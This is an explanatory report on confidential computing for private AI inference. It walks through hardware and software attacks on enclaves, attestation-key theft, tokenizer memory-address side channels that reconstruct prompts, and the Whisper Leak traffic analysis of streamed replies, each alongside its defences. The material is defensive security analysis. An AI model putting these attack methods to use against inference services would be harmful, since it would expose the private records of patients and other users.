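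Intel and AMD are right that they never promised protection against this kind of attack, and Intel had published the limits in 2021. But many customers buy enclaves to avoid trusting the operator, while the manufacturers assume the operator guards the hardware. If the hospital reads on a sales page that its data is safe "even from the cloud provider", it should understand this as protection only from the provider's software and remote administrators.

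Intel recommends one technical measure, the optional integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. It should help against Battering RAM because the integrity code depends on the address, so data that appears at a different address will normally fail the check. It doesn't help against TEE.fail, which reads memory traffic without altering it.

A proper fix would encrypt every write differently and let the processor recognise old data. Intel's earlier SGX chips did this with a tree of counters, in which each level protects the one below. They covered at most 512 megabytes, while server enclaves now need up to a terabyte, or about 17 billion lines of 64 bytes. If one line can hold eight counters, the tree for a terabyte needs 12 levels and takes up about 146 gigabytes. A single read may also require several more reads to check the counters. Caching would avoid many of these,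 but a language model's server would still lose memory and speed.

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption of existing processors with an update. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest putting memory in the same package as the processor, which leaves no exposed bus but limits how much memory a server can have. The H100 GPU already has its memory in its package. As of 2026, *TEE Anchor* calls it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix for server processors.

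### A theft that needs no screwdriver

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a way to steal AMD's attestation secrets using software alone. The attack targeted Milan, the third generation of EPYC processors and the first with SEV-SNP.

Each AMD chip contains a secret root seed, which it hashes repeatedly to derive a different signing key for each firmware version, with fewer hashes for newer versions. In simplified form, version 10 gets the result of 245 hashes and version 11 the result of 244. Version 11 can calculate version 10's value by hashing once more, but version 10 can't reverse a hash to get version 11's. An attacker who breaks into old firmware should therefore be unable to sign reports as new firmware.

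Shen and Qin recovered the seed itself. They ran their own program on the Secure Processor by using a start-up code flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the part of the chip that stores the seed but not from writing to it, which let them work out the seed.

With the seed, an attacker can sign reports for any firmware version, including versions that fix the original flaw. The hospital can't protect itself by requiring up-to-date firmware, because the attacker can forge a report that lists the required version. The attacker must control the host and be able to replace its firmware, which an administrator can often do through a server's remote management system.

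In May, AMD published a security notice about the first part of the attack, but the flawed start-up code is permanently in the chip. The researchers demonstrated the complete attack only on Milan processors. A hospital with sensitive records should probably reject them.

### Proving where a machine is

For now, the most practical defence against bus attacks is to accept only machines in guarded buildings. Verifying this requires evidence that an ordinary attestation report doesn't contain.

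*TEE Anchor* does this with the unique number that the manufacturer gives each chip:

1. The cloud company reads the number from the chip's signed evidence when it installs the server.
2. It signs a certificate stating that a chip with this number belongs to it.
3. The hospital checks the attestation as usual, then compares the chip's number with the one in the cloud company's certificate.

A report forged with a stolen Intel key would fail the last check, because Intel's certificate for that key identifies the chip it came from, and the thief's chip isn't one of the cloud company's. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

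*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) uses the server's trusted platform module instead. The cloud company certifies this security chip, and the hospital checks that the chip's record of the software matches the enclave's. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations, and uses this design as one of its checks before registering a machine. Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsements, and *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out a standard format for them.

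| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's cloud-specific signing key | AMD, for a registered cloud company | Only for AMD processors, and apparently not open to other organisations |
| Intel's ownership endorsement | The machine's owner | Only for Intel processors |
| Rezabek and colleagues' design | The cloud company | Reading the security chip takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
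| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Requires costly checks, such as inspections, and a majority vote |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation with its own certificates | Still a prototype |

All of these methods depend on somebody's physical security. If the cloud company vouches for the building, the hospital again has to trust the operator that the enclave was supposed to shut out, though it trusts the operator with less than before. A remote administrator or an intruder in the hypervisor still can't read the record, and only someone with access to the hardware could carry out a bus attack. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more from being caught than it could gain from an attack. That is plausible for a company acting on its own, but *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* points out that nobody knows whether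 a government could force one to attack its own servers.

Location evidence also doesn't protect against Shen and Qin's attack. An administrator who steals the seed from a Milan server in an approved building can forge reports with an approved chip number. AMD's cloud-specific key doesn't help either, because the chip receives it through a channel that the original key protects.

Revoking a key stolen with an attack such as TEE.fail is slow, and somebody first has to notice the theft. KU Leuven says that another attack, Battering RAM, leaves no trace. A firmware update gives the chip a new signing key, but an attacker who still has the machine can extract that one too. With *TEE Anchor*, the cloud company can withdraw its own certificate without waiting for Intel. It should do so whenever it sells a server or sends one away for repair.

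### Reading a prompt from memory addresses

Lee and Jung's team needed hardware to see an enclave's memory addresses, but a malicious host can observe many of them with software. Language models are especially exposed at the first step, when the tokenizer turns the patient's record into tokens, because the tokenizer usually runs on the processor and looks up pieces of text in large tables.

The host can recover text from encrypted memory by following a tokenizer's table lookups. For example, when a record contains the word "HIV", a common type of tokenizer looks up the letters H, I and V, and then the pairs HI and IV, to see which it can join. The tables are encrypted in memory, but anyone can download a copy. Once the host has worked out where each entry is stored, it can follow the lookups and spell out the word.

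*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, TDXRay, that reconstructed prompts from an unmodified virtual machine under Intel TDX. The reconstructed prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals.

The standard defence is oblivious RAM, which makes the addresses useless to an observer. OTRO builds on a version that works like this:

1. The enclave shuffles the table into a secret order.
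2. When the tokenizer needs an entry for the first time, the enclave reads it from its shuffled position and keeps a copy in a small store.
3. If the tokenizer needs the same entry again, the enclave uses the copy and reads an unused dummy entry from the table. The host sees a read from a new, random-looking position either way.
4. After a fixed number of reads, the enclave shuffles the table again.

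The enclave searches the whole store every time, so the host can't tell whether it found a copy there.

Reshuffling is slow, and doing it during a request would make users wait. But a tokenizer's tables never change, so OTRO can keep several shuffled copies and use one while it reshuffles others. It also splits long prompts into chunks and prepares the next chunk while the GPU processes the previous one.

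A more conventional form of oblivious RAM made the tokenizer 19 times slower and tripled the average time to the first token. With OTRO, three of the four models tested were no slower than normal on prompts of 100,000 words. At 2,000 words, the wait roughly doubled, to about a quarter of a second. The hospital's 3,000-token record is near this length, so the doctor might wait an extra eighth of a second. For the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, the wait on long prompts stayed 40% to 90% above normal because the GPU read prompts faster than OTRO could reshuffle. The copies also take up 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of memory.

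OTRO doesn't hide the length of the prompt. In a test with 20,000 real prompts, an observer who knew a prompt's length in bytes was about as uncertain as if choosing among 46 equally likely prompts, or only about two for prompts over 500 bytes. These figures overstate the danger to the hospital, because the test assumes the observer already has a list of every possible prompt. A host without such a list could still notice that two requests probably contain the same record.

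### What the size of an encrypted reply reveals

An eavesdropper on the network can learn something about an AI's reply from message sizes, without access to the server. Many AI services stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS hides the text but barely changes its length. If the model writes "hepat", "itis" and " B" as separate tokens, the eavesdropper sees three messages whose sizes reflect five, four and two characters. The time between messages gives further clues. An enclave doesn't prevent this, because the eavesdropper observes the messages after they leave it.

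In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or tested whether the sizes and timing of an AI model's encrypted replies reveal the topic of a conversation. They trained classifiers on this data alone to separate questions about the legality of money laundering from unrelated questions. For many of the 28 models they tested, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of target conversations found).

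High scores can be misleading when the topic is rare, so the researchers also considered a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. For many models, they could still find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision. If a million people used a chatbot and 100 of them asked about the topic, an internet provider could identify between 5 and 20 of them without wrongly flagging anyone else. The attacker has to choose a topic and train a classifier in advance. The method doesn't recover the text, but the topic of a patient's letter may be the most sensitive thing in it.

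Padding adds meaningless bytes to each message. Adding between 0 and 64 random bytes to each token of a 300-token discharge letter would add about 10 kilobytes, a negligible amount. But random padding only partly hides the sizes, and it doesn't change the timing. Padding every message to the same size hides individual token lengths completely, but an observer can still see the timing and number of messages.

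Batching sends several tokens in each message. If the model writes 50 tokens per second and the service sends ten at a time, the eavesdropper sees 30 messages instead of 300 for a 300-token reply, and the text appears in small jumps every fifth of a second. Microsoft's researchers also tried inserting fake messages. Each of the three defences made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral have since added random text to their streamed messages.

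The hospital could more simply turn streaming off and receive the whole discharge letter in one message after about six seconds, since nobody needs to watch it appear word by word. If the enclave pads the message to the next multiple of two kilobytes, most letters of this length will have the same size. The delay would still show roughly how long the letter is, unless the enclave also holds every reply until a fixed time, say ten seconds after the request.

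## What it would take to become a standard layer of AI infrastructure

Web encryption existed for about two decades before most sites used it. Free certificates made it cheap from 2015, and in 2018 the Chrome browser began labelling every unencrypted site "Not secure". Nobody at the hospital now decides whether to use TLS, and its software refuses a connection if the certificate is invalid. Four conditions would have to hold for trusted computation to become that routine in AI services.

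| Condition | What would meet it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Available on most AI hardware | A provider can run any of its models in an enclave, on any chip it uses | Nvidia's recent GPUs have it, but the cloud companies' own chips lag behind |
| On by default | Customers get an enclave without asking for one | Some consumer services only |
| Checked automatically | Ordinary client software refuses a server that fails attestation | Only software written for a particular service |
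| Accepted as evidence | Auditors and regulators accept attestation in place of some other proof | Not provided for in the main laws |

### Adoption, prices and capacity

Miller estimates that enclave-based providers together handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day, or about 125 billion tokens. Phala alone received 40 to 75 billion a day until OpenRouter stopped sending it traffic, so much of the total may have depended on one company. The estimate covers only OpenRouter's traffic, leaving out Apple's, Google's and Meta's services and businesses that buy directly from a company such as Cohere, so it doesn't measure enclave-based providers' share of all AI requests.

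Enclaves have spread further in cryptocurrency, where participants have money at stake and little reason to trust each other. Allen and colleagues report that trusted computing is involved in building nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. But a few specialised companies build most of those blocks, so reaching that share took far fewer decisions than it would in AI.

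Price doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Cohere told Kerner in September that its encrypted Model Vault cost nothing extra "as of today", so the price could rise later. Tinfoil, a company that runs models in enclaves, charges $20 a month for a chat service whose users can check the protection in their browser. But Cohere's customers already pay for dedicated servers, so its price is a poor guide to what a shared service would have to charge. If protection reduces a server's output by 4%, each token costs about 4% more to produce. A 15% reduction raises the cost per token by 18%, which is harder for a provider to absorb.

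Capacity may be the tighter limit. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes an OpenAI employee named Shekar as saying that the company is acquiring confidential computing capacity to expand its private inference test. OpenAI already uses enormous numbers of GPUs, but it apparently can't just switch them all to confidential mode. OpenAI hasn't explained why, but one possible reason is that many Blackwell racks use Nvidia's Grace processor, which has no confidential mode.

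A hospital or a small provider can already rent the hardware. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure both offer confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists both clouds and AWS's Nitro Enclaves among off-the-shelf options.

The chips that cloud companies design for themselves are a bigger problem. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) reports that a Google representative said at an October 2025 workshop that the company's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the chip itself, and that more demand might get the feature onto the roadmap. Anthropic runs its models on TPUs, Amazon's chips and Nvidia GPUs, so promising an enclave for every request might leave much of its hardware idle. Demand can change this. Nvidia began its own research on protected GPUs because one customer asked for it.

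### Keeping attestation intact under Kubernetes

Many large AI services use Kubernetes to start and stop copies of a program as demand changes. The containers on a machine ordinarily share the host's operating system kernel, and an administrator can look inside them.

Confidential Containers, an open-source project, gives each pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes starts together) its own confidential virtual machine. Suppose the hospital's provider needs another copy of the model server on a busy morning. In Nvidia's reference design, the new copy starts like this:

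1. Kubernetes chooses a machine and asks it to start a pod, as usual.
2. A program called Kata Containers starts a small virtual machine inside an enclave, with a protected GPU attached.
3. Software in the virtual machine downloads the encrypted container image and unpacks it in protected memory, where the host can't read it.
4. The virtual machine passes attestation and receives the key for the model's weights.
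5. The model server starts and can receive patient records.

Kubernetes still has to send commands into the virtual machine, such as those to start a container or open a command line. A policy inside the enclave determines which of these commands the enclave will carry out. The attestation must cover this policy too. Otherwise the host could supply a looser policy, and an administrator could open a command line inside the enclave, where the patient's record is held.

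This approach is much easier to adopt than older enclaves because providers don't have to rewrite their applications. Red Hat offers it through its OpenShift platform, and Nvidia's partners include the server makers Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Cisco and Supermicro. But the design doesn't protect network connections between applications. If the model server sends part of a record to a search program in another pod, the two programs must encrypt the connection themselves.

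In its position paper on confidential computing, ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, reports a lack of mature products that combine attestation with the delivery of secrets, and warns that a complete deployment needs deep expertise. It advises customers to use the technology only when the expected security benefit exceeds the development cost.

### A common format for reference values

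The hospital's verifier has to compare the evidence with reference values from several companies: the processor's maker for its firmware, Nvidia for the GPU, and the inference provider for the virtual machine. If each company publishes its values in its own format, every verifier needs separate code for each format.

*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format, CoRIM. Each supplier publishes a file, normally signed, with the values for the parts it knows best, and the verifier combines the files. Version 12 of the 163-page draft appeared on 1 November 2026 and was still in the IETF working group's last call for comments. Some developers have started using the format before the standard is final. For instance, the US National Security Agency's tool for making reference files, described in NSA's *CoRIM*, supports it.

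The other standards are at very different stages. At the end of November, the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* listed eight published documents, two awaiting publication and 14 active working-group drafts.

| Part of the system | Progress at the IETF by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Roles and vocabulary | Published in 2023 |
| Reference values (CoRIM) | Final comments within the working group |
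| Format for a verifier's results | Working-group draft |
| Attesting devices assigned to a virtual machine | First working-group draft, October 2026 |
| Joint result for Intel TDX and a GPU | Proposal by individuals |
| Signed receipt for each AI answer | Proposal by individuals |
| Evidence of which model an enclave loaded | Proposal by individuals, updated on 25 November |

Anyone can submit an individual proposal, and many never become standards. The parts that matter most for AI are therefore the least settled, so companies will have to build them in their own ways for now.

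American government guidance on confidential computing has a similar gap because it covers processors but not AI accelerators. Elsiejang1 points out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology last updated the guidance in February 2023, five months before Nvidia shipped its first protected GPU.

### Updates that don't lock everyone out

Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies versions of the many parts one deployment depends on, including the kernel, the virtual machine's firmware, the container software and the key-release protocol. The operator has to register the hash of the virtual machine's image before the broker releases any production keys. A security fix to the kernel changes that hash, so the broker won't release keys to the patched image until someone registers the new hash.

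Suppose an image has six components, and each gets an update every two months at a different time. That produces 36 new measurements a year. If 200 customers approve each one by hand, they have to make 7,200 decisions a year between them. Some customers will approve an update late, and their doctors will find the service unavailable. Those customers may well turn the check off.

Signed releases and a transparency log can eliminate most of this work. The hospital approves the provider's signing key and the log once, and its software then accepts each logged release automatically. While the provider restarts its servers a few at a time, both the old and new measurements are valid. After the last restart, the provider has to withdraw the old measurement. Otherwise, an intruder with control of the host could bring back the old image and exploit the flaw that the update fixed.

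CoRIM also lets a supplier specify a minimum security version instead of an exact value. A rule that requires version 7 or later still works when version 8 arrives.

The drawback is that the hospital no longer reviews each release before sending records to it. A sensible compromise might be to accept firmware updates automatically but wait for an independent review of any change to the software that handles plaintext.

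Registering updates doesn't help with changes made to a server after it starts. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, worked with two companies and the University of Kansas on a draft framework for continuous verification, published in July (MITRE, 2026). MITRE described continuous trust across cloud and AI systems as a "significant unresolved challenge".

### Clients that check by default

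An iPhone checks Apple's servers without the user's involvement because Apple wrote the software on both the phone and the servers. A hospital that uses Cohere has to install Cohere's proxy, and if it adds another provider, it will probably need another program. Attestation would be far easier to use if it were part of TLS, because ordinary software could then check any provider's enclave.

A second IETF working group, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, plans an extension for TLS 1.3 that ties fresh attestation evidence to each connection without changing TLS itself, according to its charter. By September 2026, the group had adopted only a document about goals and use cases. The IETF's list of the group's documents shows that the protocols themselves were still competing proposals by individuals.

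The group writing the standard has good reasons not to hurry. It has promised to work with researchers on formal analysis during the drafting, and slides from an IETF meeting link to research on a high-severity vulnerability in an existing form of attested TLS. At another meeting, according to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT*, Paul Wouters raised a problem that formal analysis of the protocol may miss. If the TLS connection opens before attestation finishes, something has to stop the application from using it until then. Otherwise, even with a correct protocol, the hospital's software could send the record just before the check failed.

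Developers also have to decide what happens when a check fails. Sending the record anyway with a warning would make the check almost useless, but refusing to send it means a faulty verifier can stop a hospital's work. For patient records, refusal is the better default, provided the hospital has a second verifier or provider.

### What the law requires

Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI* tells customers in healthcare and finance that "in many cases regulation requires the use of confidential computing", but it doesn't name a law. None of the four sets of rules below requires remote attestation or names it as proof of compliance.

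| Rules | Provision | Relevant duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Articles 28 and 32 | Use a processor that offers sufficient guarantees, and security appropriate to the risk |
| US health privacy rules (HIPAA) | 45 CFR 164.308(b) and 164.312 | Have a contract with the provider; control access, protect integrity and record activity |
| EU financial resilience act (DORA) | Article 30, and Article 6 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 | Secure audit rights for critical services; have rules for encrypting data in use where necessary |
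| EU AI Act | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Have high-risk systems log events automatically, and keep the logs for at least six months |

Article 28(3)(h) of the GDPR requires the provider, as the hospital's processor, to allow audits and to supply the information needed to demonstrate compliance, which could include an attestation. Article 28(5) allows approved certifications and codes of conduct to count towards showing sufficient guarantees. An attestation report is not such a certificate, but a certification scheme could include attestation among its criteria.

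Enclaves are less certain to satisfy regulators when records are sent outside the EU. In 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, said it could not think of an effective technical safeguard for data sent to cloud companies that need it in readable form and are subject to excessive government access. It did not rule out that later technology would provide one. Supporters of enclaves can argue that this technology now exists, because the company never has access to the plaintext. Regulators may not agree, since the company still owns the machine on which the plaintext exists.

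The US health department's 2016 guidance on cloud computing treats a company that stores encrypted patient data as a business associate under HIPAA, even if it has no key. By the same reasoning, a provider that runs an enclave would still need a business associate agreement. Attestation could help the hospital assess its risks, but it would not by itself meet the duty in 45 CFR 164.312(b) to record and examine activity in the systems that hold patient data.

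DORA applies to banks and insurers, so it could affect the hospital's insurer but not the hospital. Its rules come closest to describing an enclave. If a financial company can't encrypt data in use, Article 6 of the delegated regulation requires it to process the data in a "separated and protected environment" or take equivalent measures. An attested enclave seems a natural way to do this, but the wording allows others. For critical functions, Article 30(3) also requires contracts to give the customer and the authorities rights of access, inspection and audit. A remote attestation report can't replace those rights.

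Under the AI Act, a tool that only drafts discharge letters probably isn't high-risk, but one that sorts emergency patients by urgency is. The rules for many high-risk systems were originally set to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so a hospital should check which date applies. If the service keeps no data, the hospital can store the required six months of logs itself. An attestation can show which program produced a log entry, but it can't replace the log.

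The UK's data protection regulator lists trusted execution environments among the technologies that can help organisations comply, which is well short of accepting an attestation as proof. ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure a whole system or to meet section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, the French security standard for cloud services. That section covers protection from non-European law and, among other things, limits foreign ownership of the provider.

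For now, large customers mostly receive contracts and certificates. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists ISO certifications, a business associate agreement for healthcare customers and a choice of regions for stored data. Certification auditors examine how a company manages staff, incidents and buildings, which an attestation does not cover. But audits happen only occasionally, while a hospital can check an attestation before every request. Attestation is therefore more likely to supplement audits than replace them.

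### The case for building it in

In 2023, the Nvidia team behind the first protected GPUs predicted that within a few years "all computing will be confidential". The prediction was too optimistic about timing, but its supporters now have a stronger argument. A provider can't leak, misuse or hand over a record it has never been able to read. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, which forced OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. With private inference and no stored plaintext, OpenAI would have had much less to produce.

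Enclaves could become standard even at companies that want strong misuse detection, if Tetali is right that enclaves can support safety checks as well as privacy.

Competition may also push providers in this direction. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 expects that business customers will come to require this kind of protection, which is now a selling point. Kerner reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the company changed its data retention, so data handling already affects which models some large buyers use.

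### The case against relying on chip makers

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* raises the objection that enclaves make the hospital depend less on its provider's staff and more on Intel or AMD, and on Nvidia. If most AI services adopted the same few chips, a single flaw or stolen signing key could affect hospitals, banks and governments at once. Much of the firmware is also closed, so outsiders can't examine everything the guarantee depends on.

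The hospital already depends on these companies, because an ordinary server has the same processors, and a secret backdoor in one of them would expose the record with or without an enclave. The enclave removes other parties from the list of those the hospital has to trust and adds no new manufacturer. But attestation adds a dependence that an ordinary server doesn't have. Customers rely on Intel's root key to tell real enclaves from fakes, so whoever controls that key could make a fake pass as real.

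That power could interest governments. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. If a US agency could order one of them to certify a signing key outside a real chip, or to sign malicious firmware, the agency could impersonate an enclave and receive the hospital's records. Whether current law would permit such an order is unclear. ANSSI's conclusion about section 19.6 reflects the related concern that encryption in memory doesn't change which country's laws apply to a supplier. Cohere, for example, signed a merger agreement with Germany's Aleph Alpha in September. The combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, but Cohere's encrypted vaults run on American chips.

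Customers can reduce this risk only partly. The IETF group is working on a standard for using several verifiers, which helps if one verifier is dishonest but not if they all accept the same manufacturer's compromised root key. A public log of firmware releases would make a secret version harder to use if clients refused any version missing from the log. ANSSI asks providers to support attestation of the entire trusted computing base, which would at least show customers all the parts they rely on.

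The third objection is that the label can reassure people more than the technology protects them. Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026) is part of a critical series that also includes "Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server". Even specialists use the terms loosely. On one page, RAND's guide describes both hardware attestation and statements that a company has approved an AI model's use. It also lists AMD's memory encryption alongside software for managing AI policies. A hospital manager who reads that a service is "attested" could reasonably think somebody has judged it safe.

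There is more evidence for this objection than for the fear of secret government orders. Phala's breached server was in a developer mode, and an attacker ran code inside NEAR AI's enclave even though the enclave was genuine. In both cases, a customer who trusted the label would have misjudged the risk.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of hardware, cloud and software companies at the Linux Foundation, partly agrees. It says that flaws in the software inside an enclave remain the adopter's problem. A summary it published of a study by the research firm IDC recommends third-party attestation and testing whether different products work together. The consortium is also trying to influence regulators and started a special interest group on regulation in 2025, according to its *Welcome to the December 2025 Newsletter* (2025). Its research budget looks modest for these problems.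 Its *Welcome to the July 2026 Newsletter* (2026) announced $91,000 in grants for two universities, chosen from 35 proposals.

The consortium's "Three Degrees" paper may be more useful to buyers. In the first degree, a company runs its software on confidential hardware. In the second, it connects attestation to its other systems, and in the third, it gives each program its own identity and access policy. The consortium calls the third degree a baseline, not the end of the process. If a provider has switched on confidential mode but its customers never check an attestation, it has reached only the first degree. It can still advertise "confidential computing" as truthfully as a provider at the third.
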